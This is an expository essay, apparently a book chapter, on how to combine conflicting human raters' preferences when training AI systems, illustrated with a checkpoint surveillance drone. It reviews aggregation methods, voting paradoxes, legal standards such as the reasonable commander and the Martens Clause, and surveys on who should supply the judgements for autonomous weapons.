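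Chhan and colleagues tested whether a few percentage points of accuracy matter by training three kinds of simulated robot with crowds of 15. They chose one crowd because the Spectral Meta-Learner's error rate was about four points lower than that of majority vote. With that crowd, robots trained using the Spectral Meta-Learner earned more reward on all three tasks than those trained using majority vote, and on two tasks they came close to robots trained on perfect labels. With a crowd for which the two rules were about equally accurate, the robots' rewards differed little. The researchers think that small gains build up because a better reward model leads to better behaviour in the next round. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one favourable crowd and ten runs of each method, and the analysis left out the two best and two worst runs.

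Another experiment tested whether the method could detect a minority with a different aim. Eleven simulated raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward fast, and four wanted it to jump high. From their choices between 100 pairs of clips, the method gave the two groups clearly different weights, separated at about zero. In a crowd of 150, split 110 to 40, a clustering program correctly found that there were two groups. When the researchers combined the labels within each group, about 1% of the minority's combined labels were wrong, and none of the majority's were.

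After more training, the robot could move fast and jump high at the same time. The two groups still had different aims, but they now preferred the same clips, so their weights no longer differed. An engineer who found no minority among the drone's operators would therefore need to check that the clips had forced the operators to choose, for example between a false alarm and a missed attacker.

A negative weight in the formula for the combined answer reverses a rater's vote. This recovers useful information from someone who has confused the two buttons, but when a rater actually wants high jumps, each of their votes for a high jump counts as a vote against it. Engineers should therefore check the weights before they train on the combined labels.

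Chhan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simulated feedback and that every rater must judge every pair. A typical simulated-robot task uses 700 comparisons, which would take 15 people roughly 9 to 15 hours in total. The method also assumes that more than half the raters share one aim.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need every rater to judge the same pairs. It gives each rater a trust value, α, which multiplies the difference between two clips' scores in the preference formula. For the clips in the earlier example, which scored 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring clip is 69% if α is 1, 50% if α is 0 and 31% if α is −1. Training adjusts the trust values and the reward model together.

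But reversing every trust value and every reward would fit the choices equally well, and the robot would then learn the opposite of what its trainers wanted. Reliable raters must therefore outnumber those who consistently choose the worse clip. When they did, the method avoided this reversal in about 99% of synthetic tests. Hosseini and colleagues also used synthetic experts in their robot experiments.

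### Error or a different aim?

All these methods estimate reliability by comparing raters with one supposed right answer. Suppose three of five operators regularly report a certain kind of truck, and the other two leave it unreported only because they are less worried about missing an attacker. Dawid and Skene's method would probably treat "report" as the correct answer and rate the other two as unreliable. Huang and colleagues explain that their "true preference" is a statistical estimate, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but their method still gives a lower reliability score to anyone who consistently disagrees with that estimate.

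Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces the problem to the different roles that raters can have. Some supply evidence about a fact, so it makes sense to weight them by accuracy. Others have authority to help decide, and their votes count because of who they are, so low agreement is not a sign of poor work. A third group extends the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule them. Coyne writes about chatbots, but a sergeant might have all three roles on one road. She supplies evidence about what is under the tarpaulin. If she is applying the commander's limit on false alarms, she extends his judgement, and if he has left the limit to her, she has some authority to decide.

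Some disagreement arises because a rater has no settled view, rather than from error or differing values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who scores the same correct explanation 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. No method of combining judgements can recover a preference that the rater doesn't have.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) tries to reduce this kind of noise without erasing real differences. Human annotators choose the most suitable actions for a robot in various scenes, and the researchers give more weight to the more consistent annotators when combining the answers. Consistency is a fairer basis for weighting values than agreement with the majority, because an operator who always waits for a 33% chance of a threat is just as consistent as one who always reports at 10%. But an operator who consistently mistakes ladders for launcher tubes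 would also get full weight, so engineers would still need to test operators on searched trucks.

### One reward model for operators who want different things

Developers usually train a reward model on several people's comparisons by pooling them as if one person had made them all. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with enough data and randomly chosen pairs, the model then ranks behaviours by a voting rule called the Borda count. Each behaviour's score is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

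Suppose the drone sees a covered truck and can move on, watch it or report it. Six of the drone's ten operators rank moving on first, watching second and reporting last. The other four rank watching first, reporting second and moving on last.

| | Preferred to moving on | Preferred to watching | Preferred to reporting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving on | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Watching | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
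| Reporting | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will favour watching, although six out of ten operators would rather the drone moved on. If the engineers leave out the clips in which the drone reports, moving on beats watching by 60% to 40%. The drone's behaviour therefore depends on whether the engineers included an option that no operator ranked first.

Operators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the six falsely claim to prefer reporting to watching, the average for watching falls to 40%, and moving on wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have this incentive to misreport.

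Because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, pooling them can also let a mild preference outweigh a serious need. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students come from well-off families and find information about grants for poorer students slightly annoying, so the model learns to leave it out. This saves the majority a little time but may deprive the others of their chance to go to college. They proved that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Engineers would have to ask the operators how much worse one outcome is than another.

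The same paper describes a way to detect hidden disagreement. Its reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. The researchers tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version explained 89% of the variation in scores when trained on the helpfulness data alone and 77% when trained on the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when trained on both.

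Engineers can treat a wide spread in predicted scores as a warning. When the researchers ranked replies by the low end of the range, the best version ranked the harmful reply higher for 13% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in recognising helpful replies fell by only two percentage points. A drone could similarly refer a decision about a truck to an operator when the predicted scores for its options vary widely.

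*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly pooling judgements can fail when users' aims conflict. In one test, a simulated user wanted a kitchen robot to open a microwave and another wanted it to move a kettle. A single reward model predicted the users' choices correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers' method finds the main ways preferences vary across a crowd, then uses a few answers from a new user to work out which mixture of these fits that person.

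| Two-task kitchen test | Choices predicted correctly | Robot completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 50% | 27% |
| New method, raters anonymous | 90% | 33% |
| New method, raters identified | 100% | 83% |

When the data did not show who had made each choice, the method still predicted preferences well, but the robot behaved little better. With four possible tasks, the robot succeeded 66% of the time when the raters were identified and less than 5% when they were anonymous. Armed forces that collect operators' judgements should therefore record at least a code for each operator, because without one they may not be able to separate the operators' aims later.

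Personalised policies suit a kitchen robot that serves one user at a time, but a drone watching a shared road can't both report a truck and ignore it. Someone still has to choose which group's judgement the drone follows.

### Protecting the group that loses most

Some rules consider how well each group does as well as its size. Suppose six soldiers staff the checkpoint and handle every false alarm, while four others drive supply trucks past it and suffer most from missed attackers. They score three possible policies from 0 to 10.

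| Policy | Six checkpoint soldiers | Four drivers | Average score | Lowest group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report rarely | 6 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Report sometimes | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Report readily | 3 | 10 | 5.8 | 3 |

The same ten people's judgements can produce different results depending on how they are combined. A majority vote selects "report rarely", and so does a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons. "Report readily" has the highest average score. A max-min rule, which maximises the lowest group score, selects "report sometimes".

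*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) summarises a method of this kind, which sorts raters' preferences into groups, learns a reward model for each group, and trains the policy to maximise the benefit to the group that benefits least. In another approach in the literature, the policy would follow each group's preferences in proportion to the group's size. This could give a chatbot's users a fair variety of answers, but at the checkpoint the system would treat two identical trucks differently at random.

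Simulations suggest that engineers have to build in protection for the worst-served users deliberately. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) tested methods on populations of 12 and 100 simulated users, and most existing methods left at least one user with almost no satisfaction. The paper's own method did best for the worst-served user in 15 of 16 settings. A more principled voting rule may not help. In a simulation with voters split 60 to 40, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compared the standard reward model with a rule designed to respect unanimous and majority preferences. The worse-off group fared equally badly under both.

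Max-min rules work only if people score policies honestly and on the same scale. If the drivers claimed that "report sometimes" was worth only 2 to them, its lowest score would fall below that of "report readily", and they would get the policy they like best. A careless rater who seems dissatisfied with every policy could also distort the result, which is one reason to apply the rule to groups instead of individuals. The rule also protects only those who are asked, so a farmer on the road gains nothing unless somebody represents him.

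### Tests with people

Few of these methods have been tested on real disagreement. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than the researchers themselves. The 2026 paper's own study had eight participants, but the researchers trained separate reward models for each, so it doesn't show how to combine their judgements.

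*Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt simulated crowds. Five volunteers compared clips of robots while the screen displayed each clip's score under the task's official reward function. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring clip because the robot in the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or took an indirect route. A simulated study would count those choices as errors. The "error rates" in Crowd-PrefRL have the same weakness, since they measure departures from an official reward that may not match people's preferences.

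Algorithms designed for one rater can also perform poorly with real crowds. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used comparisons that other researchers had crowdsourced, and suggests that mixed preferences among the raters probably explain some poor results, but did not test this. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) found that accounting for group membership improved results on people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers had picked the groups partly because those groups disagreed with the wider population, and they acknowledge that the study doesn't show an advantage over other methods that use group membership.

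In the closest test with people of combining raters' judgements to train an agent, Ji and Chen pooled reward models, but all the raters had the same goal in each game. None of these tests with people used military operators or combined people's conflicting aims in a machine that then had to act.

### Three officers and one attack

Even honest, competent people can reach contradictory results by voting when a decision depends on several questions. Suppose three officers consider an attack that is lawful only if the target is military and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

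| | Is the target military? | Is the harm acceptable? | Should the attack go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the attack that follows from them. If engineers store the majority's answer to every question, the program receives a clip labelled "military target", "acceptable harm" and "do not attack". With enough such clips, it might learn to associate the rejections with some irrelevant detail in the pictures.

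In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that better vote-counting cannot remove the problem. Any rule will sometimes produce an inconsistent or incomplete set of answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual answers, treats all voters alike, and settles each question by the same method from the votes on that question alone.

The engineers could count the votes on each of the two conditions and deduce the decision from the results. This procedure would approve the attack. Counting only the votes on the attack itself would reject it. If each officer has an independent 80% chance of judging each condition correctly, we can calculate how often each procedure would approve an attack.

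| | Count votes on the conditions | Count votes on the attack | Require all three officers to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful attack | 80% | 70% | 26% |
| Military target, but excessive harm | 9% | 7% | 0.4% |

Counting votes on the conditions approves more lawful attacks, but also more unlawful ones. Requiring unanimity removes the paradox, because all three officers approve the attack only if all three accept both conditions. It also blocks about three-quarters of lawful attacks. Choosing between these procedures therefore means deciding how many lawful attacks to give up to prevent an unlawful one.

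Coyne recommends splitting raters' work into separate questions and handling each in the way that suits it. This would let engineers find out why officers B and C objected. But if a program then deduces its decision from the separate answers, the engineers have already chosen to count votes on the conditions. In this case, that choice would have led the program to approve an attack that two of the three officers rejected.

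## Whose judgements should count?

Two of the three officers opposed the attack, yet a program trained on their separate answers might approve it. Three other officers might have produced a different program, so somebody has to justify the choice of raters. The table compares seven candidates on the four kinds of judgement. The evidence about them comes from legal scholarship, opinion surveys about weapons and research on self-driving cars, and none of it from a weapon trained on their judgements.

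| Candidate | Fact | Skill | Value | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate operators | Strong, if someone has checked their answers | Strong, if someone has measured their results | No special claim | No special claim |
| Commander who answers for the system | No better than their measured accuracy | Weak | Strong, within the law | Strong, as the person who must decide |
| Person who delegates to the system | No better than their measured accuracy | Good for personal style | Strong only if others don't bear the risk | Weak |
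| Military lawyers | Weak | None | Weak | Strong, as advisers |
| Panel across ranks or allies | Strong, if members err independently | Fair, when comparing clips | Depends on who appoints it | Useful for finding doubtful cases |
| The public | Weak | None | Fair on general limits, weak on single cases | Disputed |
| Civilians exposed to the system | Strong on local life | None | Strong, because they bear the harm | No authority to decide |

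### What accuracy can and cannot settle

An operator who recognises more launcher tubes should have more influence on what the drone learns to recognise. But even an accuracy score can contain a value judgement. The sergeant and the corporal are equally good at telling armed trucks from harmless ones, but she needs less suspicion to report one. If one truck in ten is armed, the reporting rates given earlier mean that in every 100 trucks she misses one armed truck and raises 36 false alarms, while he misses four and raises nine.

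| One missed attacker is as bad as | Sergeant's total harm | Corporal's total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 37 | 13 |
| 9 false alarms | 45 | 45 |
| 20 false alarms | 56 | 89 |

The usual score, the percentage of correct answers, corresponds to the first row. It gives the corporal 87% and the sergeant 63% because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. An engineer who picked raters by that score would fill the training set with judgements from people who report rarely, and the drone would learn to report rarely although nobody had decided that it should. Engineers can avoid this by scoring how well operators separate armed trucks from harmless ones, and asking someone else to set the threshold for reporting.

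*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) makes the boldest case for judging by results. Hua argues that a learning weapon may comply with the law better without a human approving each attack, and that it should need no further human control in use if its compliance is predictable enough. Designers might even program it to minimise civilian harm. On this view, the best raters would be those whose labels lead to the fewest violations.

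However, someone must decide how much civilian harm is excessive before violations can be counted. A weapon designed only to minimise civilian harm would never fire, so its designers would also have to specify how much harm a given military advantage can justify. Hua's argument works better for distinguishing a tank from a bus, where results can show who was right.

### The commander who answers for the system

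Commanders' judgements have a claim to count because of their legal responsibility, even if they are no more accurate than anyone else's. The law already gives commanders duties to prevent violations, and they can be punished for failing. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on responsibility in human-AI teams, holds that a responsible commander must understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limits, and restrict where and for how long it operates.

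The American government takes a similar position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021), it prefers to ask whether machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators, rather than whether a human controls them. If the drone is there to carry out a captain's intention, the captain should decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

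*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes a procedure for this. Commanders would write "advance control directives" setting out how an autonomous weapon should act on their behalf. They would work through simulated situations, with time to see the consequences and reconsider, and the state would then ratify the directive. The procedure identifies both who supplies the judgement and who approves it. A captain might direct the checkpoint drone to report any truck with more than a 20% chance of being armed, but to take a second look at ambulances.

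The procedure also suits situations where correcting the system later is difficult. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a military system may act while cut off from its headquarters, or faster than a commander can intervene.

Commanders disagree, though, and a driver's safety would depend on which captain had written the directive. A new captain might also inherit instructions that she would never have given. The state could narrow the differences by ratifying directives only within outer limits, and a directive could lapse when its author leaves the post. Neither safeguard would make the commander good at judging what is under a tarpaulin, so the directive should set thresholds and restrictions, and the drone should learn to recognise objects from checked labels.

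The person who delegates a decision has a weaker version of the same claim. DARPA's work with medics is based on the assumption that people will hand over difficult decisions more willingly to software that shares their priorities. This is a good reason to adapt software to its user when the user bears the consequences, but in triage the patients bear them, and on the road the drivers do. The user's preferences can still decide between options that the law and the commander both allow.

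### The reasonable military commander

Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide upon an attack are already responsible for judging whether it is proportionate. Lawyers assess their decision by asking what a reasonable military commander would have concluded in the same circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. The test allows for experience and honest differences of opinion, but good faith alone does not excuse a conclusion that no reasonable commander would have reached.

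A developer might infer that experienced commanders should label the training data. If so, the standard also determines what information they should see. Hindsight helps with labels of fact, and an engineer should correct "launcher tube" to "drainpipe" as soon as somebody inspects the object. But hindsight distorts labels of reasonableness, because the rater must consider only what the commander could have known. The same clip may therefore need two labels, "harmless truck" and "reasonable to report". To judge reasonableness, the rater also needs the intelligence reports and the commander's aims, which drone footage doesn't contain.

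Averaging the commanders' answers is harder to justify. The legal test is what a reasonable commander could conclude, and several different answers may meet it. If the median officer would accept 50 civilian deaths for a target, it does not follow that 60 is unreasonable. Nor does it follow that 50 is acceptable, because a whole group of officers can be too permissive.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes a tension between the significant margin of appreciation that the law leaves commanders and the precise parameters that software needs. Developers therefore have to convert judgements of quality into quantities. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support software could reduce proportionality to computation and weaken commanders' own reasoning, even though a human still makes the final decision.

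One of Dorsey's examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which American forces used in past campaigns. If expected civilian deaths exceeded this number, a commander had to seek a superior's approval. It did not define what was lawful, but a number like this can become the starting point for everyone's thinking. A developer could argue that commanders have numbers in mind anyway. Writing the number down does let others inspect it, but doesn't make it a legal judgement. The reasonable commander is more useful for reviewing a decision to launch a system than for supplying labels in bulk.

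Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raise a problem that would remain even if every label were legally correct. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not require them to. A commander may hold fire out of mercy or caution, while an autonomous weapon may systematically use all the force the law allows. The authors regard the freedom to refrain as part of human dignity, and object to fully autonomous weapons, even ones that follow the law more precisely than soldiers do.

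Combining judgements can remove that restraint from the record. Suppose three commanders in ten would decline each of ten lawful attacks. If a different commander considers each one, about three of the attacks won't happen. A program trained on the majority's answer will learn to carry out all ten. Making it hold fire at random three times in ten would not reproduce mercy, because the program would have no reason for sparing one target and attacking another.

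### Military lawyers

Lawyers have the most relevant training for legal judgements, and armed forces already employ many of them. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes a Pentagon advisory board's count of more than 10,000 military and civilian lawyers in the US Department of Defense. These lawyers train troops, advise on plans and policies, help with investigations and counsel commanders during operations.

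Lawyers could help most before labelling begins. If a lawyer notices that the definition of "enemy vehicle" includes ambulances with radio antennas, one correction can prevent thousands of bad labels. Lawyers could also review clips on which raters disagree.

But lawyers usually advise commanders, who make the decision. A lawyer who marks an attack "lawful" has not said that anyone should carry it out, and a program that treats the mark as an instruction would have the fault that Shany and Shereshevsky describe. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) also observes that distinction and proportionality can offer soldiers little guidance in a dilemma, and that small changes in context can greatly alter the moral assessment. A lawyer's label on one clip may therefore be a poor guide to a similar clip. These are good reasons to let lawyers rule out options,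 explaining why in writing, and to let the commander choose among the rest.

### Can an army take a vote?

A panel's judgements would be less likely than a single commander's to reflect one person's blind spots. A sergeant, a pilot, an intelligence analyst and a medic notice different things, and members from allied forces might question habits that one army takes for granted. Allies also have a practical interest in being included, since their troops may operate beside the system.

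The traditional objection is that armies decide by command, not by vote, so a colonel's decision stands even if three lieutenants disagree. Soldiers need to know quickly whose order to follow, and if an attack goes wrong, an investigator needs to know who gave the order.

This is a strong objection to voting during an operation, but training happens months earlier, when there is time to consult. Commanders routinely hear conflicting advice from their staff before giving an order, and a panel's result could be another form of advice, which the commander may adopt, change or reject. Rank should count for nothing on questions of fact, because an order cannot change whether an object is a drainpipe or a launcher tube. The commander still decides questions of value, though the panel can show how far opinions differ.

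Rank could also bias the panel's answers. If a colonel speaks first, the lieutenants may defer to her, and the panel's five answers will contain little more information than one. Members should record their answers separately before discussing them.

Allied panels face a further difficulty because their governments accept different treaties and set different rules. Suppose three allies limit the expected civilian deaths from one kind of attack to 0, 20 and 50. A system trained on the average limit, 23, would break the first two countries' rules. The allies could adopt the strictest limit whenever they operate the system together, or give each country its own setting. Under both arrangements, each government remains answerable for the rule its forces follow.

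### Who answers for an average?

Combining judgements can produce a decision that no individual made. Suppose five officers say that the drone should report a truck when the chance that it is armed reaches 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 60% respectively. The average is 30%, which none of them chose. If the engineers use the average, the drone does not report a truck with a 25% chance of being armed, and the truck attacks the checkpoint. Three of the five officers would have reported that truck, and so would the drone if the engineers had used the median, 20%.

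It would be unfair to blame the two cautious officers, who answered honestly and may not have known how their answers would be used. The engineer who chose to average the officers' answers made an important decision, but perhaps saw it as routine statistics. Hua accepts that delegating value-laden judgements to a machine weakens the causal link between a human's decision to kill and the use of force. Averaging the answers weakens that link further, before the machine is switched on.

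Miller proposes command responsibility as a model for defining human control. Under that doctrine, a commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The model gives one person a reason to understand the system before using it. But the doctrine fits machines imperfectly, because a drone cannot commit a crime or be punished. It would also be unjust to hold a captain responsible for a software threshold she had no way to discover.

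Responsibility would be clearer if a named official approved the combined threshold before the drone entered service. The raters would be responsible for judging honestly, the engineers for explaining how they combined the judgements, the official for accepting the result, and the captain for using the drone where it was suitable. Investigators would also need the officers' individual answers, because the 30% figure doesn't show that they were split into two groups.

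Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends that states explain in their doctrine how they will maintain the standard of civilian protection if they use AI in applying force. It warns that the standard could gradually fall as armed forces accept limited human judgement and rely on probabilities. A state could carry out this recommendation partly by specifying who approves thresholds and label definitions.

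### The public conscience

The Martens Clause is the other legal standard that seems to specify whose judgement counts. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Under its modern form, in cases that treaties do not cover, civilians and combatants remain protected by international principles derived from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

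In a post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017), the philosopher Rob Sparrow sets out three readings of the Martens Clause. On the narrow reading, the clause is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies. On the broad reading, public conscience is a source of law in its own right and could make a weapon illegal. On the moderate reading, the clause is a guide to interpreting existing rules.

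Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause, and that the opinions of the public and of governments show what public conscience requires. If that is right, the public has a say in which decisions a machine may make. It doesn't follow that members of the public should label drone footage, because the clause concerns whole weapons and practices and, even read broadly, gives no method for deciding whether to report a particular truck.

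Measuring public conscience is also difficult. Good Authority reports the objection that public opinion is too fickle, divided and easy to manipulate. Sparrow adds that the relevant public is the whole world, which nobody knows how to poll reliably, and that few people know enough about the weapons. He doesn't think relying on experts would solve the problem, because many are citizens of the countries that develop these weapons and have close ties to those countries' armed forces. He therefore looks to open debate, in which people have to give reasons that others might accept, and calls its conclusions, rather than a sum of opinions, the public conscience.

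The surveys support some of this caution. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention had the least support in every country. But people's views on military AI in general depended most on whether they thought AI benefits society, and principled opposition to lethal autonomy mattered mainly for their views on the autonomous defence system.

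People's answers also depend on how the weapon is described. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises an American experiment in which 41% supported autonomous weapons described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61% when the weapons were described as more effective and as protecting American soldiers. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that Americans' attitudes depend on how error-prone they believe the weapons are compared with human-operated ones. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, found that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

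Horowitz concluded from his experiments that it was too early to say autonomous weapons violate the public conscience (*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a reply on the same international-relations blog, objected that he had prompted people to think about usefulness and left out moral concerns. If so, he had measured when people will set their moral concerns aside.

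Both sides have a point, because the questions mixed facts with values. Someone who opposes a weapon because she expects it to make more mistakes may accept it if tests prove her wrong, but test results won't persuade someone who thinks machines should never decide to kill. A better survey would state the error rate and then ask whether using the weapon is acceptable. The answers could help a government set general limits, which officials and lawyers would still have to turn into rules for a particular system.

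### Machine ethics by vote

Some researchers have gone further and used public preferences to make individual decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Visitors chose, for example, whether a car should hit pedestrians or sacrifice its passengers. The researchers built a model of these preferences. When a car faces a new dilemma, their system combines the predicted preferences into a choice without holding a new vote.

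The best argument for this approach is that engineers have to program something, even when society hasn't agreed on a principle. A vote gives the people affected some influence over a decision that a company might otherwise make in private. The approach can also cover situations that no voter has considered.

Critics doubt that the result should be called ethical. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) examines a related model of Moral Machine answers and argues that describing people's preferences does not show that acting on them is right. If the public's choices reflected prejudice, developers could leave race and ethnicity out of the model, but that would be their own ethical choice. The model would then no longer describe the culture accurately, and it still would not rest on an ethical principle.

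A second criticism concerns minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) illustrates how researchers can represent a person's preferences as a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome. In its example, two imaginary people both want fewer deaths, but one would rather sacrifice pedestrians and the other would rather sacrifice passengers.

Suppose 60% of voters give a weight of +1 to saving passengers over pedestrians, and 40% give it −1. The average weight is +0.2, so the car will always save the passengers when the number of deaths is equal, which is the opposite of what the 40% want. Their votes can change the outcome only when the numbers differ, by lowering the average weight.

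The problem is worse for weapons. Drivers are sometimes pedestrians, so they have some reason to consider both sides. Voters in the country that sends the drone will probably never drive past the checkpoint, and may give little weight to the people who do. A vote can legitimately settle how much risk a country's own soldiers should accept, but not how much risk foreign civilians should accept, because they had no vote.

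### Do soldiers and civilians disagree?

There is only weak evidence for the common assumption that soldiers would be more willing than civilians to use autonomous weapons. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), who studied future Australian officers, note that the literature generally shares this assumption, although earlier surveys concentrated on civilians. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports an American survey in which military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public did. Many of those who opposed a campaign by non-governmental organisations for a ban did so because they thought only the military should make such decisions, not because they disagreed with a ban.

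For *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum surveyed 239 employees of the Dutch defence ministry, 149 of them military, and 294 civilians recruited online. Everyone read a scenario in which a drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul attacked an approaching vehicle, killing four passengers and five children playing nearby. In one version a human operated the drone, and in two others it was autonomous. Respondents then rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

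| Average rating | Defence staff: human-operated | Defence staff: autonomous | Civilians: human-operated | Civilians: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| I trust it to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 | 40–43 | 40–43 |
| Its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | 29–31 | 29–31 |
| The drone is to blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

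Both groups worried more about the autonomous drone than the human-operated one, but only the defence staff trusted it less. The groups differed most over blame. Civilians blamed the autonomous drone more, while defence staff blamed the human-operated one more. Perhaps the staff thought that a machine cannot deserve blame and were looking for a responsible person, but the survey had no question about reasons.

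The researchers warn against comparing the two samples directly. Neither was representative, colleagues passed the military survey to one another, and nobody had tested the questions beforehand. Comparisons within each group are more reliable because respondents read different versions of the same story. These comparisons give developers little reason to expect permissive answers from soldiers and cautious ones from civilians.

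### The people under the drone

Civilians on the road have the strongest moral claim to be heard, because they would suffer from both kinds of mistake. They also know things the operators do not. A farmer could explain that covered pickups carry irrigation pipes to market every Thursday, or that drivers speed up at the bend because of snipers. In Kabul, the strike team mistook events in an aid worker's day for signs of an attack, but someone who knew the city might have recognised them as ordinary.

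People also answer differently when they imagine themselves as the target. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports a 2015 poll in which 71% wanted their country to use remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones, but only 60% would rather be attacked by remotely operated ones. Most respondents were presumably somewhere safe when they imagined being attacked. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey people in active war zones, including Ukraine, so their results cannot show what people who live under armed drones would choose.

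An army would object that these civilians might refuse to accept any risk, that some support the enemy, and that asking them could reveal what the drone looks for. The last two concerns are good reasons not to show these civilians current footage or let them set the reporting threshold, but weaker reasons not to consult them. Soldiers at the checkpoint also have an interest in the answer, and nobody excludes their judgements because of it.

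To avoid revealing anything about current operations, developers could ask displaced residents about old or invented clips. Residents could correct the labels given to ordinary behaviour and say how they would weigh longer searches at the checkpoint against a greater danger of attack. The commander would still set the threshold, but with both the farmer's and the sergeant's answers on record.
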